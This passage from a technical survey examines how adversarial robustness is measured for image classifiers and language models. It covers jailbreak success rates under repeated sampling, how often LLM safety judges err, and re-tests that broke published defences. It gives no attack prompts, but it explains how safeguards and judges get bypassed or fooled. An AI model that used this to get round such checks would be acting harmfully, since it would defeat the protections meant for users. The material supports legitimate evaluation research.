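
If a request has exactly these probabilities and the attacker may only send it unmodified, both Qwen models are robust at τ = 1% and Mistral is not. At τ = 0.1% none of them is robust, and at τ = 25% all three are. If the attacker may also use the templates, all three fail at any threshold below 78%, and Mistral goes from looking the least robust to looking the most robust.

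The tree leaves out improbable continuations, so if the judge is right, the method can only underestimate h. The 18 templates are also a tiny part of S(x). Both omissions make the model look more robust than it is, as a failed attack on an image classifier does.

### How many samples it takes

A tester who cannot calculate h has to estimate it from samples. The limit for clean random draws applies here to the responses to one prompt, so the estimate covers only that prompt. To conclude with 95% confidence that h is at most τ, the tester needs about 3/τ samples, none of them harmful, which is 300 for τ = 1% and 30,000 for τ = 0.01%.

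It also covers only the settings used in the test. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to one prompt at two temperatures (a higher temperature makes the model choose less probable tokens more often). They saw no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

Angell and colleagues measured what small samples miss. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models without any jailbreak, and compared a single greedy response with 10,000 random ones:

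| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe and only slightly less safe than Phi-4. With 10,000 responses per request, Llama responded harmfully to nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4.

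Drawing 10,000 responses per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses more often, then weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighting corrects for the oversampling, and the method let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so a low h at one prompt is weak evidence about the rest of S(x).

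A single harmful response shows only that h is above zero, not that it is above τ. If an attack produces one harmful response in 10,000 attempts, a model may still be robust at τ = 1%. To show that h is above τ, the tester has to sample the successful prompt again, and should leave out the original success, because the prompt was chosen for that success and counting it would bias the estimate upwards.

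Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful attacks, three times each, against the model that had originally failed. Of the 186 replays, 125 (67%) succeeded. The replays used a stricter test of success, which may explain part of the drop, but randomness probably contributed too.

Nazeri and colleagues offer a stricter way to establish a failure. If the tester can read the model's probabilities, they can add up the probabilities of all the distinct harmful responses they find. The sum is a lower bound on h, however the tester searched. Once it passes τ, the prompt and the list of responses prove that R_τ = 0, provided the responses really are harmful.

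### When another model decides what counts as harm

A tester checks whether an attack on an image classifier has worked by comparing two labels. Deciding whether a paragraph of text is harmful requires judgement, and testers usually leave it to another language model, called a judge.

If the judge labels a harmless response as harmful (a false positive), the tester records a success that never happened. R_A can then be 0 although R is 1, which the original definitions ruled out. If the judge labels a harmful response as harmless (a false negative), the tester records a failure although the attack worked. The tester then misses that input as well as those the attack did not find.

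We can extend the formula for the overestimate to include both errors. Suppose that a share v of the requests is vulnerable and the attack really succeeds on a share a of all requests, so that it misses v − a. The judge recognizes a share t of the real successes and wrongly reports a success on a share f of the other requests. The measured success rate is then ta + f(1 − a), and the measured robustness exceeds the true value by

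(v − a) + (1 − t)a − f(1 − a).

Reported robustness can differ from true robustness because of the attack's misses, the judge's false negatives and the judge's false positives. Suppose that 60 of 100 requests are vulnerable and the attack succeeds on 40. The judge recognizes 36 of these successes and wrongly counts 12 of the 60 failures as successes. The tester therefore counts 48 successes and reports 52% robustness, when the true figure is 40%. If the judge had wrongly counted 30 failures instead of 12, the tester would have reported 34%, which is below the true figure. The tester can't tell from the attack's results alone whether the reported figure is too high or too low.

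Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models on which attacks have a true success rate of 50%, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured success rates can still be 46% and 60% if the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% and 30% for the second model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

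More attempts make false positives more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, 392 attempts produce at least one false positive on 98% of requests. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would affect 63% of the requests in an experiment like that of Angell and colleagues, so false positives could account for some of the harmful responses they reported. Testers who search longer to reduce an attack's misses therefore need a more accurate judge.

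A defence can also miss the same harmful responses as the judge used to evaluate it. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the defence filters its outputs with that same judge. The judge would then rate the defence as perfectly safe, even if harmful responses got through.

### A test of the judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared judges with people on responses from actual attacks. The experiment used 100 harmful requests, four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, five attacks and four judges. One of the attacks sent the unmodified request repeatedly. People rated 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The researchers also checked 90 labelling assignments and agreed with the outside labellers' harmful-or-harmless verdicts 95% of the time.

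On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were only slightly more accurate than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives their average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a response harmful would not have helped much. For one judge on Llama-3.1-8B, a harmful response scored higher than a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Combining judges did not solve the problem either, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

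These accuracies come from an unusually hard set of responses because the researchers, to save labelling effort, included only those that a fifth judge had already called harmful. That left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognize. The "coin flip" therefore applies only to suspected successes. The judges' accuracy on all responses would probably be much higher, but the suspected successes determine the reported success rate.

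By the paper's counts, people found 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful, or 22%, so more than three quarters of the fifth judge's positives in this sample were false. (The text prints 78% beside 1,437, apparently because the two percentages were swapped.) The sample was not representative of any one attack, so 22% is not a general correction factor.

The paper corrects success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of its positives that are real:

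corrected success rate = judged success rate × precision.

If a judge labels an attack successful on 40 of 100 requests and its precision is 60%, only 24 of those successes are real (40 × 0.6). Correcting for the false ones lowers the attack's success rate from 40% to 24% and raises measured robustness from 60% to 76%. In one comparison on Gemma-3-1B, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after this correction.

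At τ = 0, the correction restores the old rule. If the precision is accurate, the attack really succeeded on about 24% of requests, so absolute robustness is at most about 76%. Both the attack's misses and the judge's false negatives would lower the true figure further. The false negatives cannot be estimated from this experiment because nobody labelled the responses that the fifth judge classified as harmless.

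The multiplication assumes one flagged response per request. With three flagged responses and independent errors, the chance that at least one is real would be 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. The gain is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake about every response to a request.

Some language tasks don't need a judge. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Most of their attacks count as successful when an irrelevant text outscores a relevant one, which a computer can check exactly. For models that return a yes-or-no decision, Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, derives a version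 of the original inequality. As the number of test cases grows, 1 minus the attack success rate approaches an upper bound on robustness, under stated assumptions and for a fixed family of attacks.

Jain and colleagues also used fixed checks, such as whether a reply contains a forbidden code. These are easier to audit than a judge but can still be wrong. For example, a check may miss a secret that the model reveals in the middle of a refusal.

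### Are automatic attacks too weak?

Schwinn and colleagues argue that automatic attacks on language models overestimate robustness. Attacks on image classifiers could generally break every undefended model, whatever its size. Automatic attacks on language models typically succeeded on well under 100% of requests, even when the model had no special defence, and people still found jailbreaks that the algorithms missed. Other researchers achieved success rates near 100% by combining human-written prompts with automatic search.

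Adversarial prompts are hard to find because text is discrete. An attack on an image classifier can follow the gradient by changing pixel brightness slightly, but an attack on a language model has to replace whole tokens, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. In tests where solutions were guaranteed to exist, two attacks missed most of the known ones. Certificates are of little help in finding the true robustness, since Schwinn and colleagues expect the gap between attacks and certificates to be even wider for language models than for image classifiers.

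The argument was well supported in early 2025, but it applies less well to some later automatic attacks. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an automatic attack on GPT-4.1-mini that, with 1,000 attempts per request, succeeded on 99.97% of requests according to one judge and 98.43% according to another. False positives may have raised both figures. Even so, an attack that looks weak after a few attempts may look strong when given many more.

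### Predicting the results of stronger attacks

Running a large set of attacks on every model takes a lot of compute. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) studied whether tests that need much less could predict the outcome. They attacked 33 open models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters, using six methods that together produced 727 candidate prompts for each of 300 harmful requests. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any candidate worked. The full set took about 29 minutes per request on one graphics processor, while sending the unmodified request took about a second.

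Their main results are a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94 between the low-compute tests and the full set. The 0.94 comes from the simplest test, which sends the request unmodified. That test's linear fit was poor, so the 0.87 apparently comes from another test, which manipulates the model's internal representation of the prompt. The simple test is therefore good at predicting which of two models will do better against the full set, but not how well either will do.

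A developer could reasonably use the test to choose between versions of a model before running a full evaluation. But it predicts ρ_A for these six attacks, and ρ may be much lower. Suppose the six attacks succeed on 10%, 20% and 30% of requests to three models, and the true shares of vulnerable requests are 70%, 80% and 90%. A test that ranks the models correctly has a perfect rank correlation with both sets of numbers, but it doesn't show that, for each model, another 60% of requests are vulnerable and all six attacks missed them. If all three models were vulnerable at every request, the ranking would only show how easily these attacks found the weaknesses.

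The success rate of the unmodified request would be an even worse estimate of vulnerability, because it was generally below 5% except for models that the full set of attacks broke almost completely. The low-compute tests and the full attacks also used the same pair of judges, so shared judging errors may have raised the correlations. The relationship may not hold for a new defence, because a developer could train a model to refuse plainly worded requests without making it more resistant to disguised ones.

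### How the budget changes the result

The number of attempts affects only the empirical result for image classifiers, but it can affect both notions for language models. If the threat model allows 100 attempts at a random output, that limit helps determine whether the language model is absolutely robust. The number of attempts the tester makes determines only how much of any vulnerability the test finds. A tester who stops after ten attempts has tested a weaker attacker than the threat model describes.

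Jain and colleagues show how large this effect can be with 945 trials on 21 tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could learn from earlier replies.

| Defending model | Attack success after 1 round | Attack success after 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
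| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Both columns come from the same saved trials and differ only in how many rounds they count. Each model defended in 315 trials. If the trials were independent, no successes in 315 would give a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the success rate after one round. That limit would be correct for a one-round attacker but far too low for one with 15 rounds. The success rate was still rising at the 15th round, so the second column does not show its final value.

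Part of the increase came from attackers learning from their earlier attempts. On three of the tasks, attackers who could see those attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, while attackers who could not see them succeeded in none, although both had 15 attempts. The formula for independent attempts therefore does not apply to an adaptive attacker.

Feng and colleagues measured the effect of many more attempts, treating them as independent. For their strongest attack on GPT-4.1-mini, the share of requests for which every attempt had failed fell from 16.35% after 20 attempts to 6.7% after 50, 1.19% after 200 and 0.03% after 1,000. The ranking of two other attacks reversed as attempts increased. The attack that did better with a single attempt had fallen behind by 15 attempts, and after 1,000 its success rate was 75%, compared with 93% for the other.

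Such reversals happen because the average success rate doesn't show how success is spread over the requests. Suppose one attack always works on 10% of requests and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance of working on each attempt, whatever the request. With one attempt per request, both succeed on 10% of requests. With 50 attempts per request, the first still succeeds on 10% and the second on about 99.5%.

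Feng and colleagues use this spread to predict results for untested budgets. A simple method estimates each request's success probability from 100 attempts and calculates what would happen with 1,000. It underestimates the risk because it assigns a probability of zero to any request for which all 100 attempts failed, which treats a failed attack as proof of robustness. Fitting a smooth distribution to the probabilities instead reduced the average error from 12.04 percentage points to 1.66. But that distribution assumes no request has a probability of exactly zero, so its predicted success rate always approaches 100% as the budget grows. Although it can forecast an attack's results, it therefore can't identify requests on which the model is absolutely robust.

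Unequal budgets can also make one attack look better than another when it isn't. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, but the first could succeed with any of 392 responses per request, while the second had only one. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared attacks under limits of 50 and 10 interactions and found that some depended on the larger budget much more than others. According to *Fair ASR* (2026), many evaluations still run each attack with its original search settings, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

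*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its results as the estimated amount an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on a required share of the requests in one area of harm. Where every candidate jailbreak failed, the entry is "more than $14.2k" at 95% confidence. This estimate assumes that the attacker works through the same pool of candidates, so an attacker with a better source might spend much less.

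## When does an attack's failure rate invalidate a robustness claim?

A developer may claim that a model is robust at one image, that it is robust at 60% of images, that it is more robust than another model, or only that a certain attack usually failed. An attack's misses matter differently for each of these claims, and different evidence refutes them:

| Claim | In symbols | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
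| The model is robust at this input | R = 1 | One adversarial example for this input |
| The model is robust on at least a share r of inputs | ρ ≥ r | Failures on more than a share 1 − r of inputs |
| Model 1 is more robust than model 2 | ρ₁ > ρ₂ | Proof that ρ₁ is no higher than ρ₂ |
| This attack leaves a robust accuracy of q | ρ_A = q | A different result from the same attack with the same settings |

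*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example of a refuted robustness claim about one input. PGD, run with 200 iterations and ten random restarts, could not change a model's classification of a handwritten 8 at ε = 0.1. A complete verifier then found a permitted change that made the model classify the digit as a 2, so the model was not robust at that image despite the failed PGD attack.

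A single new adversarial example hardly affects a claim about a share of inputs. On a test set of 10,000 images, it lowers robust accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. To refute a claim of 60% robust accuracy on that test set, an attacker has to show that the model fails on at least 4,001 images, including those it misclassifies without any attack. If the claim is about the whole distribution, the attacker also has to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 test images, the margin is about 3 percentage points, so a measured robust accuracy of 59% would not refute a claim of 60%, but 55% would.

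A claim about a particular attack is usually true and easy to check, but it implies little about other attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a strong defence must also withstand future attacks within its threat model. The result of one attack becomes misleading when people treat it as a claim about ρ. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that developers can make such a claim implicitly when they present a measured robust accuracy as evidence that a defence is reliable.

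### What counts as a refutation

An adversarial example refutes a robustness claim only if it satisfies the claim's threat model. Carlini and colleagues discuss a defence claimed to be robust to changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance. If an attacker fools it by changing each brightness value by less than 0.1, the result may be useful, but it does not refute the claim. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by 0.1 gives a Euclidean distance of about 5.5, well above 1.5.

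For language models, the test requests also have to match the claim. An earlier study used ten requests to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activities, and reported attack success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests and judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers a permitted request has not broken the rules, so counting that answer as a successful attack does not refute a claim that the model follows them.

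Arithmetic is enough to rule out some robustness claims. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes a defence with a reported accuracy of over 60% on MNIST at ε = 0.5. At that radius an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no model can exceed about 10%. The defence's reported accuracy was also higher under attack (94%) than without an attack (83%). Its developers explained that the defence removes noise from the images. Carlini replied that leaving the images unchanged would then be a stronger attack than theirs. He changed one line of the evaluation code and accuracy fell to 0%. The developers revised the defence twice, and each time another one-line change broke it.

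*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) traced a similar impossible result to its cause. In tests of defences for models that process both images and text, reported robust accuracy peaked at 85.3% under the strongest attack, although the undefended model's clean accuracy was 66.5%. The defences apply a correction to each image, and this correction alone could turn an ordinary mistake into a right answer, which the evaluation counted as robustness. When the researchers gave credit only for images that the model had classified correctly before the attack, the impossible results disappeared.

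Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so a clean accuracy of 83% rules out a robust accuracy of 94%, but not one of 50%. Before Carlini changed the code, a claim of 50% robust accuracy at a small radius would have lacked good evidence, but nobody would yet have shown it to be false.

### Refuted or unsupported

A claim is refuted if evidence shows it is false, and unsupported if the evidence offered for it is too weak to establish it. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a flawed evaluation to a flawed proof of a theorem that may still be true. Finding a mistake in a proof is also far easier than refuting the theorem.

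Researchers had generally expected critics of a defence to produce adversarial examples, which is harder than finding a flaw in its evaluation. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that such a flaw should be enough to reject the robustness claim, because a defence should be assumed not to be robust. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. That is reasonable, since a developer can easily overestimate robustness by running a poor attack, and a critic may have to invent a new attack to show the error.

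The original attack on Sarkar and colleagues' defence missed most of the planted adversarial examples, so its failure to break the defence did not support the robustness claim. The claim was refuted only when the corrected attack broke the defence almost completely.

A good defence can also have a flawed evaluation. Carlini and colleagues note that some of the strongest known defences, such as PGD-based adversarial training, do not satisfy every item on the checklist they propose. A critic who treated each missing item as a refutation would have rejected one of the few methods that later held up.

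### The break-even miss rate

For claims about a share of inputs, we can calculate how many misses it takes to undermine the claim. Suppose that a developer claims ρ ≥ r, where r is below the clean accuracy c. The earlier correction formula gives ρ = c − (c − ρ_A) / (1 − m). This is at least r exactly when

(c − ρ_A) / (1 − m) ≤ c − r.

Solving for m shows that the claim is true if and only if the miss rate is no higher than

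m* = 1 − (c − ρ_A) / (c − r).

We can call m* the break-even miss rate. If ρ were exactly r, a share c − r of all inputs would be vulnerable. The attack broke a share c − ρ_A, so m* is the share of vulnerable inputs that it would have missed. With a clean accuracy of 90% and an empirical robust accuracy of 60%, the results for different claims are:

| Claimed robust accuracy, r | Vulnerable inputs if ρ = r | Inputs the attack broke | Break-even miss rate, m* |
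|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 30% | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| above 0% | up to 90% | 30% | 67% |

A claim of the full 60% is false if the attack missed even one vulnerable input. A claim of 50% holds if the attack missed fewer than a quarter of the vulnerable inputs. If r is higher than ρ_A, m* is negative, so the attack has already refuted the claim on the tested inputs.

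At r = 0, the break-even miss rate is ρ_A / c, the raw failure rate. Suppose an attack fails on two thirds of the inputs that a model classifies correctly, and also on two thirds of inputs known to be vulnerable. It would fail just as often against a model with no robustness at all, so its failures are no evidence of robustness. We can't interpret a raw failure rate of 67% without knowing how often the attack fails on vulnerable inputs.

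A verifier found that the MNIST network at ε = 0.4 had an exact robust accuracy of 51.02%. Its clean accuracy was 73.87%, its accuracy under PGD was 60.78%, and PGD's miss rate m was about 43%. For a claim of 55%, m* is 5.78 / 18.87, or about 31%, which is below m, so the claim fails. For a claim of 50%, m* is 10.78 / 23.87, or about 45%, which is slightly above m, so the claim stands. Both verdicts necessarily agree with the exact value because the miss rate was calculated from it. The example therefore checks the algebra but cannot show how well the rule works when m is only an estimate.

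### Where the miss rate comes from

A measured miss rate above m* may refute the claim or only leave it unsupported, depending on how the tester measured the rate. If other attacks or a verifier found the missed adversarial examples on the same model and test inputs, those examples refute the claim directly. In that case the tester hardly needs the formula, because the share of inputs that remain unbroken is already below the claimed share.

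If the miss rate comes from planted examples or from another network, it only makes the claim unsupported. The tester has shown that the attack often fails on those cases, but the weakest part of the method is the formula's assumption that it fails equally often on the real ones.

A miss rate measured on one network can be wrong for another, even a similar one. Tjeng and colleagues tested two MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. Both had the same kind of certified training, but one was larger. Their figures imply that PGD missed 21% of the vulnerable images on the smaller network and 34% on the larger one. Suppose a developer had claimed that the larger network had a robust accuracy of 77%. Its clean accuracy was 88.84% and its accuracy under PGD was 80.30%, so the claim fails if PGD missed more than about 28% of the vulnerable images (m*). The claim would have seemed to hold at the smaller network's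 miss rate, but the verifier showed that the true robust accuracy was below 76%.

The error can be much larger between models that differ more. Croce and colleagues compared attacks on three MNIST models at five radii each. PGD with 10,000 starts gave robust accuracies that were on average about 10 percentage points above the lowest found by any attack, and 50 points above it in the worst case. Subtracting the average error from the worst-case result would have removed only about a fifth of the known overestimate.

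This objection is serious, but m* is still useful when nobody knows m exactly, because it shows how wrong the estimate of m would have to be to invalidate the claim. If an attack misses between 5% and 15% of known vulnerable inputs across several tests, a claim with an m* of 50% is fairly safe. Whether a claim with an m* of 14% holds depends on which test most resembles the real inputs, and the tester may be unable to determine that.

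The measured miss rate also has sampling error. Suppose clean accuracy is 90%, the attack leaves 60%, and the developer claims 50%, so m* is 25%. The tester runs the attack on 50 inputs with known adversarial examples, and it misses 10. The estimate of m is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 31%. This interval includes m*, so the test does not show whether the claim holds. With 100 misses in 500 inputs, the interval is about 16% to 24%, and the claim holds if the attack's miss rate is the same in the robustness evaluation.

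If the attack misses none of the 50 known cases, m could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The correction formula then gives an absolute robust accuracy of at least about 58%, again assuming the cases are comparable. Errors in c and ρ_A add further uncertainty, so the tester needs a margin between the whole interval for m and m*.

### Why no single threshold works

Because m* depends on the claim and the model, no fixed rule, such as rejecting any evaluation whose attack misses more than 20% of known vulnerable inputs, suits every case. Suppose two models each have a clean accuracy of 90%, and the attack's miss rate is 20% on both. The first has an empirical robust accuracy of 88% and its developer claims 85%, so m* is 60% and the claim easily stands. The second developer's claim of 55% fails, because that model's empirical robust accuracy is 60%, which puts m* at 14%.

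Published thresholds are therefore conventions. The 95% pass mark in Zimmermann and colleagues' binarization test is a sensible requirement for a good attack. But even a 5% miss rate would invalidate a claim that ρ equals ρ_A, while an attack with a 30% miss rate might support a modest claim.

*AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests how well AI models can attack published defences, counts an attack as successful if it reduces accuracy to less than half of clean accuracy. One defence had a clean accuracy of 89.0%, and the best attack reduced it to 62.9%, so the defence did not count as broken, although the attack would have refuted any claim above 62.9% on those inputs. Conversely, if a developer claims only 20% accuracy under attack and an attack reduces accuracy from 90% to 30%, the defence counts as broken although the attack does not refute the claim. The convention is useful for comparing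 attackers on many defences, but it does not show whether a particular claim is true.

### When a ranking reverses

The model with the higher robust accuracy under an attack can be less robust in truth, if the attack works worse on it. Consider two models with the same clean accuracy:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, c | 90% | 90% |
| Empirical robust accuracy, ρ_A | 60% | 65% |
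| Inputs the attack broke, c − ρ_A | 30% | 25% |
| Miss rate, m | 10% | 50% |
| Vulnerable inputs, v | 33% | 50% |
| Absolute robust accuracy, ρ | 57% | 40% |

Model 2 scores 5 points higher than model 1 under the attack, but its true robustness is almost 17 points lower. If model 1's miss rate stays at 10%, model 2 is less robust than model 1 once its own miss rate exceeds 25%. A developer can therefore raise a model's ranking without making it more robust, by adding something that happens to obstruct the attack.

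Equal miss rates guarantee that two models are ranked correctly only if their clean accuracies are also equal. Suppose the attack misses half of the vulnerable inputs on both models. The first model has a clean accuracy of 95% and an empirical robust accuracy of 60%, and the second has 80% and 58%. The attack broke 35% of inputs on the first model, so 70% were vulnerable and ρ is 25%. It broke 22% on the second, so 44% were vulnerable and ρ is 36%. The first model looks better because it makes fewer mistakes on clean inputs, but it also has many more vulnerable inputs for the attack to miss.

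Attack results alone can rarely prove a ranking wrong, because they give only upper bounds on robustness. To refute the claim that model 1 is more robust than model 2, a critic needs an upper bound for model 1 that is no higher than a lower bound for model 2, and the lower bound has to come from certificates. The critic can do without certificates only if attacks break model 1 on every input, since no model can be less robust than that.

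PGD left two of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks with almost the same robust accuracy at ε = 0.1, 95.89% for the one with certified training and 95.90% for the one with adversarial training. The verifier computed an exact value of 95.62% for the certified network, but it ran out of time on some images for the adversarially trained one and could only place the value between 92.79% and 95.79%. The adversarially trained network may be slightly more robust or almost 3 points less robust, so these results don't support a claim that either network is better.

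*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports a reversal in the ranking of two CIFAR-10 models, listed as "Mixing" and WRN-28-10. AutoAttack gave them robust accuracies of 68.06% and 67.75%, respectively. After a sequence of nine other attacks, the figures were 67.37% and 67.60%. The new lead is only 23 of the 10,000 test images, which is well within sampling error, and more attacks could reverse it again. But the experiment does show that AutoAttack's results were too weak to support the original order. Three other models in the same comparison lost between 0.07 and 0.13 points, so any claim of robust accuracy slightly below their AutoAttack figures survived.

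Changing the attack can change a whole ranking. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested the same image classifiers with two sets of attacks and found a rank correlation of 0.64 between the results. Under AutoAttack, the average robustness score fell from 0.2 to 0.04, while a few adversarially trained models still scored around 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers consider AutoAttack less suitable for their benchmark, which combines robustness with other qualities, because these few models then dominate the overall ranking. But the lower scores are more accurate estimates of ρ. If almost all the models fail under a stronger attack, their order under the weaker one mainly shows how well they resist the weaker attack.

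A ranking claim also needs to specify the radius, ε. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by robust accuracy in Euclidean distance and found that 17 of them moved by at least five places as ε changed. They propose ranking models by the area under the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. This avoids choosing one ε, but the areas are still estimated using attacks, so unequal miss rates can distort this ranking too.

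Claims that one attack is better than another can fail in the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the problem to a medical trial that measures two-year survival under a new treatment and three-year survival under the old one. An earlier study had given each jailbreak about 50 chances per harmful request but recorded only one response to the unmodified request. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, 83% of the requests got a harmful response at least once. The best of the study's 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the new result does not prove that the jailbreaks were useless, but it leaves the claim that they beat simple repetition unsupported for most of them.

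### How published claims have fared

Most published defences that researchers have carefully re-tested were less robust than claimed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists several early examples. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detection methods they studied, and later work circumvented seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference because those seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

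Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence using knowledge of how it works, were almost unknown in evaluations in 2017. About a third of the defences examined in 2018 had been tested with them, and by 2020 nearly every new defence was. Almost all the original evaluations of the 13 defences had included adaptive attacks, but many developers had reused one that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

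Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas and left out some that seemed likely to fail in the same way as others. Because the sample was not random, we cannot conclude that all defences of the time would have failed. But they reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they did not pick the cases after seeing which attacks worked. They offered their code or adversarial examples to the developers of every defence. One group did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks were effective.

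These attacks refuted the published robustness figures but not the ideas behind the defences, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques may improve robustness. In most cases, though, accuracy under the new attacks fell to the level of a model without the defence, so no evidence of an improvement remained. Many developers had also claimed that combining their technique with adversarial training gave more robustness than either method alone, but Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations did worse than adversarial training alone.

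Language-model defences have a similar record. In 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported attack success rates above 90% against most of 12 recent defences. Most of the 12 had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

If defences similar to a new one have usually failed, the new one probably has many vulnerable inputs, and the developer's own failed attack has to be a good one to outweigh that expectation. Adversarial training deserves more trust because it has survived years of attempts to break it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers clean accuracy and does not protect against kinds of change outside its threat model. Certificates based on randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer, avoid the problem of missed attacks, but they typically cover only very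 small changes and take a lot of computing.

### Do relabelled training images count against a claim?

Jung and Szyller tried a different way to challenge robustness claims. They deliberately created inputs at which a model was likely to be weak, and called them canaries. Their main experiments used CIFAR-10 and a network called ResNet-18. For a model with PGD-based adversarial training, the audit worked as follows:

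1. Train a reference model on the normal data, and use it to find training images that a small change might push into another class.
2. Replace the labels of 1% of the training images, or 500, with the most likely wrong class. A picture of a horse might now have the label "deer".
3. Train a new model on the altered data with the defence.
4. Keep only the canaries for which the new model gives the false label. There were 337 of these.
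5. Run PGD for 20 steps at 8/255 to push each of them back to its original label.

PGD succeeded on 91.10% of these canaries. An ordinary attack on the same model, aimed at wrong labels, succeeded on only 36.82% of the test images that the model classified correctly. Smaller changes of up to 4/255 were enough to return 61.13% of the canaries to their original label. On models trained with two other methods, MART and TRADES, the ordinary attack had similar success rates of 35.49% and 38.65%, but the success rates on canaries were 88.59% and 64.29%.

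The canary attack starts from an image the model gets wrong and makes the model give the right answer. If we compare the model's answers with the true label, the horse it calls a deer is an ordinary mistake, and R is already 0 before the attack begins. The attack's success counts as a robustness failure only under the prediction-change definition, which compares the model's answers with each other. The 91.10% is therefore not a corrected value of the 36.82%.

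Jung and Szyller also chose canaries that were probably close to a boundary between classes. Training had to make the model accept a false label for each canary although similar images have the true label, so it is unsurprising that a small perturbation restores the true label. Their comparison of selection methods helps separate the effect of choosing such images from the effect of the false labels. With TRADES, the attack success rate was about 39% for ordinary images, 52.27% for canaries with randomly chosen images and labels, and 64.29% for selected canaries. About half of the increase for selected canaries therefore appeared without any search for weak images, but this estimate is rough because the model had learned only 88 of the random canaries.

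Jung and Szyller do not present the audit as a refutation of ordinary robust accuracy. They observe that a claim about a share of inputs already allows for some failures, and that the audit does not show how a model performs on an average sample. Robust accuracy on the normal test set was 49.43% for the adversarially trained model without canaries and 51.31% for the one with them. The claim that such a model classifies about half of ordinary test images correctly under this attack is therefore compatible with the canary results.

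The audit is evidence against the broader claim that a defence makes the model's answers stable around everything it has learned. If the real training data contain wrong labels, the model's answers near the mislabelled images may be much less stable than average. Robust accuracy alone would also not show the difference between TRADES and the other two methods.

A single canary could have refuted a certified defence's claim, because a certificate guarantees that no permitted change will alter the answer at that input. Jung and Szyller tested two certified defences and found no successful attack within any positive certified radius. But the certificates were much weaker for canaries. With randomized smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. With the other defence, about 4.6% of the canaries had a certified radius of zero.
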